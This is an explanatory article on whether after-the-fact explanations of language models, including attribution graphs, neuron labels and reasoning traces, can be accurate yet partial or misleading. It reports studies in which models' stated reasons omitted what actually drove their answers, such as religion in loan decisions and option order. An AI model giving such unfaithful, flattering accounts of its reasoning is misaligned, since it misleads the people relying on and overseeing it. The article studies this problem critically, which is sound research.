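# Whether after-the-fact explanations of large language models can be accurate yet partial or misleading

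## What an after-the-fact explanation of a language model is

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, a contract or the first line of a poem, it computes which piece of text should come next, adds that piece, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why or how a language model produced an output, given after the model has produced it. People who want such an account have to get it afterwards because the model returns its answer without a readable record of how it got there. The explanation may come from the model itself, from researchers who have examined its internals, or from a second model that translates those internals into English.

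### From text to numbers and back

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two operations in each layer. Attention moves information between token positions, so the list for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. Then a network of simple units called neurons processes each position separately. The list at one position after one layer is called an activation, and it is the model's internal state at that point. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

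The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does to the lists. They stay the same from one prompt to the next, whereas every input produces new activations. *Kimi K3*, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion weights, 93 layers, and lists 7,168 numbers long, according to its model card. If we count one activation per layer, the model produces about 670,000 numbers for each token and about 670 million for a loan application of 1,000 tokens.

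Kimi K3's weights are public, but nobody can tell from reading them how the model would treat a loan applicant. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains why. Developers design a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the model masters its task, but they do not write the resulting behaviour, so no line of code contains a rule about debt. Each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do several unrelated jobs.

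Activations are no easier to interpret. They hold a great deal of information about what the model is computing, but a person sees only raw numbers. One likely cause is superposition. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons, and no single number stands for "debt" or "Texas". Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that they can treat as one unit. They train a second network to reproduce the model's internal signals from a large stock of these patterns, using only a few at a time. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic.

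### Kinds of explanation

The simplest kind of post-hoc explanation highlights the input words that mattered most. One way to find them is to delete or mask each word in turn and measure how much the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of a model checking a claim about the Rodney King riots, where the highlighted words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Highlighting single words cannot show that two words mattered together, such as a name in the claim and the same name in the evidence, so some methods highlight pairs of words or phrases.

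A self-explanation is a model's explanation of its own output. For example, when asked how it worked out that 36 + 59 is 95, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one (Anthropic, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025). Such explanations are often plausible, but *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) warns that they may bear no relation to the computation that produced the output. The model generates a self-explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation matches the earlier computation.

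Other explanations start from the model's internals. Researchers can label a neuron or feature by collecting passages where it is active and working out what those passages have in common. Lindsey and colleagues labeled one group of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku "say a capital" this way, but they describe their labels as very rough interpretations that miss considerable detail.

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features connect on one prompt. It has a node for each active feature and an arrow wherever one feature feeds another or feeds the output. The strength of an arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* is *a* × *w*, where *a* is how active *s* is on this prompt and *w* is the strength of the connection. Lindsey and colleagues drew such a graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" features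 feeding "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". To check this, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the model and switched on "California" features instead, and the output changed to "Sacramento". So the model does use the two-step route, but they also found a shortcut alongside it, which a one-line summary of the graph would omit.

The newest kind translates an activation into ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated an activation from Claude Opus 4.6 at the end of a couplet's first line. The translation described a verse likely to end on "rabbit", though the model had not yet written any of the second line.

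All of these are approximations. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats this as the common limitation of post-hoc methods, because each relies on a stand-in for the model's own computation. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons with features throughout a small 18-layer model, the substitute's top choice for the next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, they add correction terms that make the substitute match the original exactly, but nobody can interpret those terms.

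### Reasoning traces

Many current models write out steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer, so the trace is not strictly an after-the-fact explanation. In Sun's notation, a model that explains itself afterwards generates an answer *y* from the input *x*, then an explanation *z* from *x* and *y*. A model that reasons first generates a trace *r* from *x*, then the answer *y* from *x* and *r*. The answer can therefore depend on the trace but not on a later explanation.

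A model's answer need not depend on the reasoning trace that precedes it. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes traces that do part of the computation from rationalisations, where the model has already settled on an answer and the steps play no part in producing it. The two look similar to a reader, so traces raise the same questions as explanations that follow the answer, and people use them for the same purpose. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 recent papers that work with reasoning traces. They found that 217, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, treated the trace as a true account of the model's computation and based a method or a safety argument on it. These counts are estimates, because OpenAI's GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts.

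Users may not see the trace itself. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the thinking text that Claude returns is a summary of its reasoning, never the raw version. A developer who reads it to find out why Claude gave an answer is reading a summary of a trace that is itself an account of how Claude reached the answer.

### The answer, the explanation and the reader's confidence

Suppose a bank uses a model to judge loan applications, and the bank's policy is to decline anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income and approve everyone else. Ruth earns $5,000 a month. Her file lists monthly payments of $1,800 for her mortgage and credit cards and $500 for a car loan. The model declines her application with this explanation: "Debt payments come to 46% of income, above the 40% limit."

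Suppose the file also shows that Ruth paid off the car loan in March. Her true figure is 36%, and under the policy she should get the loan. The model missed that line, arrived at 46% and so declined her. Its answer is wrong, but its explanation faithfully describes how it reached that answer. A loan officer can find the mistake by comparing the explanation with the file. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that tests of faithfulness should not use human-supplied correct answers, because people need explanations of a model's errors as much as of its successes.

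Suppose instead that Ruth is still paying for the car. Then the 46% figure is correct, and so is the decision to decline. But when the bank's auditors rerun the application with her debts set to zero, the model still declines it. When they restore the debts and change only her postcode, the model approves it. The explanation is correct about Ruth's debts and the bank's policy, but it is false as an explanation because the model did not base its decision on her debts.

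In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of loan applications that differed in one detail. In one pair, the finances were identical and only a sentence about the applicant's religion differed, yet Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other. In one reasoning trace, the model described the ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable concern. In the other, it said good credit outweighed that concern. Neither trace cited religion. The researchers drew only one response per version, so chance could account for any single reversal. The results over 2,500 applications are stronger evidence. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, which is a small effect. Where its decision flipped, only 12.4% of responses cited religion as a reason, so a reader of the traces would rarely have learned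 of the effect.

A trace can also contain bad reasoning and still accurately report the model's reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes experiments on school mathematics in which models learned from traces after researchers had randomly shuffled some of the tokens. The models kept nearly all their accuracy, although none of the traces they wrote passed a validity check. This shows that right answers can follow invalid steps, but not whether those steps were faithful to the computation, and the paper makes no claim either way.

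The loan officer reads the same sentence about Ruth whether the model has missed the paid-off car loan or has gone by postcode, so she cannot tell from the sentence alone how far to trust it. Checking the 46% against the file would expose the car-loan mistake. If the model had gone by postcode, the same check would reassure her, and she would be right to trust Ruth's result but wrong to extend that trust to the next hundred applicants. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a worst case of this type, in which a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that is plausible (convincing to its reader) but unfaithful.

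Trust can also be well placed when the explanation doesn't describe how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights more and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words played no part in producing those outputs. So an experiment showing that people do better with explanations doesn't prove that the explanations are accurate.

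### Partial, misleading and flattering

So far the explanation of Ruth's result has been either true or false of the model. In the next case, both her debts and where she lives affect the decision. She is still paying for the car, and the auditors find that the model would approve her if she had less debt, or if she had the same debts but lived across town. The sentence about the 46% now gives one real cause of the decision but omits the other.

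The explanation is partial because it leaves out some of what influenced the output. Leaving something out is not necessarily a fault. The explanation also omits how the model converted her weekly wage into a monthly figure, but that omission wouldn't lead anyone to mispredict the model's decision.

Leaving out the postcode, by contrast, leads a reasonable reader to conclude that the model declines everyone at 46%, which is wrong for applicants across town. An explanation is misleading when it leads such a reader to false beliefs or predictions about the model, even if every sentence in it is true, as here.

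It is also flattering, because the omission makes the model look as if it applies the bank's rule to everyone alike. An explanation is flattering when its error makes the model look better than it is. If the explanation had been "Declined because of the postcode", without mentioning debt, it would still have been partial and misleading, but it would have made the model look worse than it is. An explanation can also flatter a model by making it look more orderly or more human. "I checked her income, added up her debts and, with some regret, compared the total with the policy" does both if the model didn't follow those steps and nothing in it corresponded to regret.

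The sentence about Ruth's debts seems to show that an explanation can be accurate and also partial, misleading or flattering, but that depends on how much an accurate explanation has to contain. Barez and colleagues require a faithful trace to disclose every critical cause, and by that standard the missing postcode makes the sentence unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that an explanation in words compresses the reasoning, so it is unreasonable to expect it to include every influential factor. On that view the sentence could be incomplete but still faithful, though the loan officer would be just as wrong about the applicants across town.

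## What makes an explanation accurate, and how accuracy is tested

### Faithfulness and plausibility

As Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the judge showed, an explanation can be plausible to people without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Some systems, for example, have a separate component that explains each decision, and developers train it on human-written explanations. It learns to produce text that sounds like a person's reasons, but nothing in its training ties that text to how the system decided.

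Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, describe a language model that judged whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. It picked option B, "plausible", and explained that throw-ins are common in football. With the two options swapped, it picked B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders like Silva don't usually take throws. Each explanation sounds reasonable, but neither mentions the order of the options, the only thing that had changed.

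People can judge plausibility by reading an explanation, but they can't judge faithfulness that way. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply a set of correct explanations to mark others against. Researchers instead work out what else should be true if an explanation is faithful, and check that. Jacovi and Goldberg found that these checks rest on three assumptions:

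- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method therefore fails if it gives different explanations for two models that behave identically.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method therefore fails if its explanation changes when the input and output have barely changed.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Deleting the words that an explanation highlights should therefore change the output, and deleting the other words should not.

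All three are open to doubt. Two programs can add numbers equally well by different methods, and words often matter in combination. This may be why, according to Agarwal and colleagues, researchers still have no agreed measure of faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is simpler than the model and so loses information, which means it will always be wrong on some input. Researchers had nonetheless made a habit of declaring a method unfaithful after finding one such input. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs. If both debt and postcode affect Ruth's loan, "above the 40% limit" may describe the model well for applicants in her postcode and badly for applicants across town.

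### Three standards of accuracy

If accuracy comes in degrees, we need to know what to measure. An explanation of a model's internals could be accurate because it correctly states the causal role of an internal state, gives enough information to identify that state, or lets a reader predict the model's behaviour. A very small network from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that these are different standards.

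The network receives a number and returns the same number. In between are three units. If the input is 3, unit 1 holds 3, unit 2 holds 0 and unit 3 holds 3. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so it is 2 × 0 + 3 = 3. Unit 1 does not enter the sum at all. Now compare three explanations of this network:

- "Unit 3 carries the signal from the input to the output." This names a real causal role, since changing unit 3 changes the output. But a reader could not work out from it that unit 3 holds 3 and not 30, or what the output will be.
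- "Unit 1 holds a copy of the input." A reader who knows the input can now write down the exact value of unit 1. But that value has no effect on the output.
- "The network returns whatever number it receives." A reader can predict every output from this, but learns nothing about any of the units.

Each sentence in the list is true but meets only one of the standards. Each standard needs its own test. Researchers test causal roles by intervention. For natural language autoencoders, they use reconstruction to test whether a description identifies an activation. Simulatability measures whether readers can predict the model's answers. A good result on one test doesn't show that an explanation would pass the other two.

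### The Dallas intervention

Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph for the Dallas prompt had a "Texas" step between "Dallas" and "Austin". The graph describes the substitute network they built, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They tested the hypothesis by changing the real model's activations.

The researchers first inhibited one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value. If the graph is right, inhibiting "Dallas" should weaken "Texas" and "say Austin" but not "say a capital", which depends on the word "capital" in the prompt. This is what happened, and the model named other state capitals instead of Austin. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

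In a stricter test, the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features. They found the "California" features by running a second prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noting which features were active where the "Texas" features had been. When they activated these features and inhibited the "Texas" ones, the model completed the Dallas prompt with "Sacramento".

Interfering with a model can change its output in many ways, so a change alone would prove little. Here the labels implied one particular output word, and the researchers had fixed the labels and groups before they measured any effects. The result is strong evidence that later parts of the model take a state from these features and produce its capital. The "Texas" step is therefore accurate for this prompt by the causal standard.

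Swapping in "California" does not show how much the model normally relies on that step and how much it relies on the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", which the graph also contained. It also does not show that "Texas" fully describes the features. They could hold other information too, for example about the American South, and the swap could still produce "Sacramento".

Some of the agreement between graph and model is also automatic. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so features before that layer respond directly as the graph implies, even if the graph is wrong about the model. Later features and the output can respond differently, so the researchers treat changes in the output as their most important evidence.

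The Dallas prompt is a success that the researchers chose to present. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In some other swaps on the same prompt, where the replacement was not a US state, they had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A test is informative only if a false explanation would probably fail it. One way to check this is to run the explanation method on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so if the method explains it equally well, the quality of the explanation is not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

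This check began with image classifiers. Researchers explained their decisions with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared maps from a trained network with maps from an untrained network of the same design, and with maps from one trained on randomly shuffled labels. Only two of the methods fully passed both comparisons, according to a later review, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). The 2018 paper also showed that an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using a network, gives results that look much like saliency maps.

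The task, as well as the method, can cause a failure on this check. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, there is little for a map to highlight except the digit, whatever the network has learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, two common methods passed because their maps of the trained network highlighted the right object and looked different from maps of a random network.

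Language models have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to find features. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and made copies with random weights. They extracted features from both the original and random models, and had another language model label a sample of the features. To score a label, they gave it to a language model along with passages in which some words were marked, and asked whether the feature was active on those words.

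In many settings, labels for the random models scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, and in the largest model the results overlapped. Lenient scoring alone doesn't explain this, because the scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced each input word's numbers with new random numbers every time the word appeared.

The labels on the random networks may well be true. A random network still turns the same word into the same numbers, so a feature can respond reliably to one word, and a label naming that word will predict when the feature is active. But an accurate label doesn't show that the model learned anything. Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random models differed in how many distinct words activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract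 concepts. In random models, features in later layers still responded to only one word or a few.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Their analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the standard procedure made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper collects similar results from AI, where feature labels, circuits and even some causal methods have produced plausible explanations of random networks.

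Its own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. One set classified film reviews as positive or not from the activations of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Words such as "terrible" are in the input from the start, and some of that information survives even a random network, so the result doesn't mean that BERT ignores sentiment.

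The same control can also support a finding. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. They explained about 45% of the variation using only the numbers the model looks up for each token, before any further processing. After layers with random weights, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers raised it slightly above 45%, and by the last layer the gap between the trained and random versions was far too large to be chance. The model had therefore learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

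### Incompatible explanations of one network

A random control can show that a network has learned something, but several incompatible explanations of what it learned may remain. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network small enough to check exhaustively. It had two layers of three neurons, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program can compute XOR in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". They tried to determine which method the network used and where in the network it was carried out.

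One common approach is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right outputs when everything else is removed. The researchers found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then tried to assign each neuron in a circuit a logical step, such as "and" or "or", that fitted all of that neuron's values. Each circuit allowed 535.8 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

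They also worked in the other direction, starting from a candidate method for computing XOR and searching for neurons that could be carrying out its steps. To count as a match, the neurons had to respond to interventions exactly as the method implied. They tried only two methods and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. So a researcher who tested either method would have found perfect causal evidence for it, even though most of these explanations contradict one another.

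Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the layer size from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest interpretation did not narrow them to one, because several were equally simple. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the extra tasks left less of the network unused.

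It is uncertain how far these counts apply to language models, which are much larger but also perform many tasks at once. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that large language models might not have this problem, but argue that anyone who believes so must show why.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example of how one network can support conflicting explanations. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If we switch off B, the output is still always correct, so the explanation "only A matters" passes the test. "Only B matters" passes equally well if we switch off A instead. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 is a more revealing test. The network then outputs 1, but it would output 0 if only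 B mattered. Setting B to 1 rules out "only A matters" in the same way, so the correct explanation is that both units matter.

The same difficulty could arise in a language model that has both a two-step route and a shortcut to the same answer. If either route were enough to produce "Austin", removing one would leave the answer unchanged, so that route would look irrelevant.

### Labels that hold on one set of texts

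Researchers label a neuron from the passages that activate it, so the label depends on which passages they search. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT. Among questions from the website Quora, the neuron was activated most by questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia sentences, it was activated most by descriptions of events that began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". In a sample of novels, it was activated most by sentences about people taking out objects like a business card or a walkie-talkie.

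Any one of these collections would have suggested a clear label that the other two contradicted. Across four collections, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They also tested random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons with no expected meaning. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 82% of the sentence sets from random directions, compared with 80% for real neurons and 14% for randomly chosen sentences.

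Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the top sentences in almost any direction are close together and have something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the top sentences, and the direction's apparent meaning, change with the collection.

Automation made labelling possible on a much larger scale. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 then used each label to guess how active the neuron would be on each word of a passage, and the label's score was the correlation between those guesses and the real activity. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 still wrote worse labels than people did.

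Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 of the highest-scoring labels. They wrote new sentences containing words that each label covered, and the neuron was active on only 64% of them. They also searched for words that activated the neuron, and the label covered only half of these. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

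A label can score well and still be partly wrong if the test passages don't reveal the error. Each score used ten passages, five where the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and GPT-4 labels it "years 2000 and 2001". The five top passages will contain "2000", and the five random ones will probably contain neither year. If so, the label fits all ten passages, even though the neuron doesn't respond to "2001".

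Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the causal role their labels suggested. For a neuron labelled "years", they could give the model "The year after 2023 is" but replace the neuron's value with the value it takes for another year. If the model used that neuron to represent the year, its answer should change to match. They found no evidence that the neurons they tested played such a role. A label may therefore help a reader guess when a neuron is active even if the model's answers depend on something else.

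### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

Interventions can mislead too, as the three-unit network shows. Unit 1 copies the input but has no effect, unit 2 is always 0, and unit 3 determines the output. Makelov and colleagues use this network to examine subspace patching, in which researchers run a model on one input, record the activation along one direction, and paste it into a run on another input. If the output changes accordingly, they conclude that the direction holds the information they were looking for.

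The units hold 7, 0, 7 in a run on 7 and 3, 0, 3 in a run on 3. We patch the direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally from the first run into the second. The runs differ by 4 in unit 1 and by 0 in unit 2, but the patch has to change both units by the same amount, so it adds 2 to each. The units in the second run now hold 5, 2, 3, and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7.

The patch makes the network behave exactly as if its input were 7. But units 1 and 2 contribute nothing to the output in ordinary runs, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude from this result that they store the input and pass it on. The patch switches on unit 2 based on a difference in unit 1 that normally has no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway.

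They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands some milk to someone. The model correctly prefers "Mary" as the next word, and the researchers wanted to find where it stores the order of the two names. They searched one layer for the direction whose patch most weakened this preference. Patching the best direction reduced the preference by 46.7%, but patching the entire layer did not reduce it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the reduction dropped to 13.5%. A direction in the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer behaved differently. Patching it reversed the preference on average, and removing the part that could not affect the output made little difference.

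Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the examples from real models resulted from how that team trained and evaluated its directions.

The definition has a weakness, which Makelov and colleagues acknowledge for the three-unit network. It depends on how the activation is divided into units, and the network's own units are only one option. If we rotate the axes, the supposedly illusory direction becomes the one that carries the signal, and the other two become the inert and dormant pair. They reply that in a real model this would mean mixing activations from different components, which is much less natural. A layer might also contain two real signals that usually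 cancel out, and the patch might disturb that balance. They think this unlikely, because their results suggest it would have to happen in a great many layers.

According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argued that the explanations still let researchers predict and control the model. Both sides can be right because they are defending different claims. Changing this direction in GPT-2 Small does change the answer, but the failure of the whole-layer patch is good evidence that the model doesn't use the direction to store the order of names when nobody interferes.

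The Dallas swap is less open to this objection because the researchers took the "California" features from a prompt that had activated them without interference. They did not search for a change that would produce "Sacramento".

### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers run a model a limited number of times and infer an explanation from the results, much as a pollster infers public opinion from a sample. They should therefore state how uncertain they are and which alternative explanations they have ruled out.

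A researcher would specify three things in advance: which questions the explanation should answer about the model, what form it may take, and how to measure a wrong answer. A question might be "What would the model output if we set this unit to 1?" The error of an explanation *e* is then

*L*(*e*) = the average, over questions *q*, of *D*(the model's true answer to *q*, the answer that follows from *e*),

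where *D* measures how far apart the two answers are. If even the best explanation has a large error, then explanations of that form don't suit the model. If several have the same small error, the researcher should report all of them. In the network with units A and B, a researcher who had only tried switching units off would report that either unit is sufficient, and would not pick one.

The alternatives can include networks with random weights, networks with only one block of layers randomised, and networks at an early stage of training. The researcher applies the same method to *B* such networks and counts the number *k* on which it scores at least as well as on the real model. The p-value is then

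*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

With 20 alternative networks, none of which matches the real model, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

What a test result means depends on which alternative it is compared with. Doing better than random networks shows only that training made a difference. For the Dallas prompt, a more interesting alternative is that the model had memorised "Austin" and used no "Texas" step. In that case, activating "California" should have left the answer unchanged, so the answer "Sacramento" is evidence against this alternative. The model could still have used both memorisation and the "Texas" step.

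These checks take fairly little compute. They don't require retraining the model, several of the alternatives take at most one run to compute, and researchers can reuse saved activations. Narrowing down a set of rival explanations takes far more compute because it requires additional interventions, possibly a prohibitive number. In a large model, researchers also don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the rival explanations, and the paper describes finding such interventions as an open problem.

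Researchers would also have to give up some of their more striking results. The BERT probes beat guessing by an impressive margin, but their results are unremarkable compared with those from random networks. A list of rival circuits is also harder to use than a single diagram. Researchers can still choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer, but the procedure makes that choice visible to others.

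One objection is that the field needs better methods more than it needs statistics. The paper replies that many of the fixes researchers have proposed, such as random baselines and limits on the complexity of probes, are themselves statistical. It does not recommend the procedure for exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses, or for studies of what people understand from an explanation. An explanation could therefore pass all of these tests and still mislead readers about the model.

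## Partial explanations and whether leaving things out makes them false

An explanation can pass an intervention test and still cover only part of what the model did. The Dallas graph identified a real "Texas" step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but anyone who takes that step for the whole story misses at least four things:

- Other prompts. The graph covers one sentence about Dallas, not how the model finds capitals in general.
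- Other routes through the network. The shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" runs alongside the "Texas" step.
- Other layers and word positions. When the same model wrote a couplet ending in "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues found "rabbit" features at the line break, before the second line had begun. Altering those features at the line break changed the model's choice of final word, but altering them anywhere else had no effect. A researcher who examined only the last few words would have missed this.
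- Signals that the tool cannot express. Part of the model's computation matches none of the features, so no label covers it.

The claim that the model used a "Texas" step for this prompt can be true despite these gaps. But the gaps undermine stronger claims, such as that the model finds every capital this way or that it would fail without the step.

### What each stage of an attribution graph removes

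An attribution graph is built from a substitute for the model's neurons, which Ameisen and colleagues call a cross-layer transcoder. Each of the transcoder's features reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the neurons' output at that layer and every later one. Using fewer features at a time makes the graph easier to read but the transcoder a less exact copy of the neurons. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder used an average of 235 features per token and had a normalised error of 21.7%, where 0% would be a perfect copy.

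A transcoder can also reproduce the neurons' output through different steps. The researchers gave their 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which it completes with "Denmark". When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, "Copenhagen" features activated a "Denmark" feature, and the two then reinforced each other through later layers. The cross-layer version compressed these repeated steps into one. The compressed graph is easier to read, but if the model does build up its answer through mutual reinforcement, the graph is wrong about the mechanism, not just less detailed.

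The researchers next freeze the attention patterns, which determine the earlier words each position draws information from. The model computes new patterns for every prompt. The researchers record the patterns for one prompt and hold them fixed, which lets them treat each arrow in the graph as a simple multiplication. The graph then shows what information moved between words, but not why the model moved it.

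An explanation can be true but leave out the reason for the model's choice. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended and offered three options, of which (B) was 1945. The model answered "B", and the attribution graph traced this answer to features on the letter B in the prompt. That is true, but it does not explain how the model chose B over A and C.

Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) partly filled this gap. Attention consists of many units called heads, each of which moves information between positions in its own pattern. The researchers broke down each head's pattern into pairs of features, one at the position receiving information and one at the position supplying it. On the World War II question, the important heads gave more weight to positions with "correct answer" features.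 Weakening those features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. The method still cannot automatically identify why a head gave less weight to the other positions.

After freezing attention, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms that make the substitute match the model exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for the given input, because the corrections differ from prompt to prompt. The exact match is also no evidence that the substitute works like the model, because any substitute would match if researchers added back everything it missed.

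The correction terms appear in the graph as error nodes, which have arrows leading out but none leading in. They influence the result, but the graph does not show what caused them. In one test, the researchers sent Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written in scrambled capitals and misspelled words. The model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers could not trace what had set off the refusal.

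Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so the last automatic stage prunes it. An algorithm ranks the nodes by their influence on the output, including influence through other nodes, and keeps those that account for about 80% of the total. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of arrows about 500-fold. Hundreds of nodes may remain, and researchers sort them by hand into labelled groups. The published diagrams show only the groups the researchers find most interesting.

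Graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can cause an output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. If the model invents an answer about someone whose name it merely recognises, the cause may be that these features were off, and the standard graph would not show them.

### How much the graphs capture

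Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gain satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. This is the broadest figure for coverage, but it is a judgement and not a measurement. They add that even in the successful cases, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues also calculate two scores for each graph. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or prompt words rather than error nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it traces influence on the output back to its source and counts only the share that began with words in the prompt. For the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

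The scores differ because gaps accumulate along a path. If every node on a three-step path gets 80% of its input from explained sources, only about 51% of the influence (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) traces back to the prompt.

Pruning lowers coverage further. On a prompt about an invented acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The default pruning setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a harsher setting left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58. The hand-drawn diagrams are smaller still, and the researchers deliberately do not score them. Diagrams of arithmetic, for example, omit features that only indicate that the prompt is about mathematics. These features are necessary, but they do not explain how the model gets a particular number.

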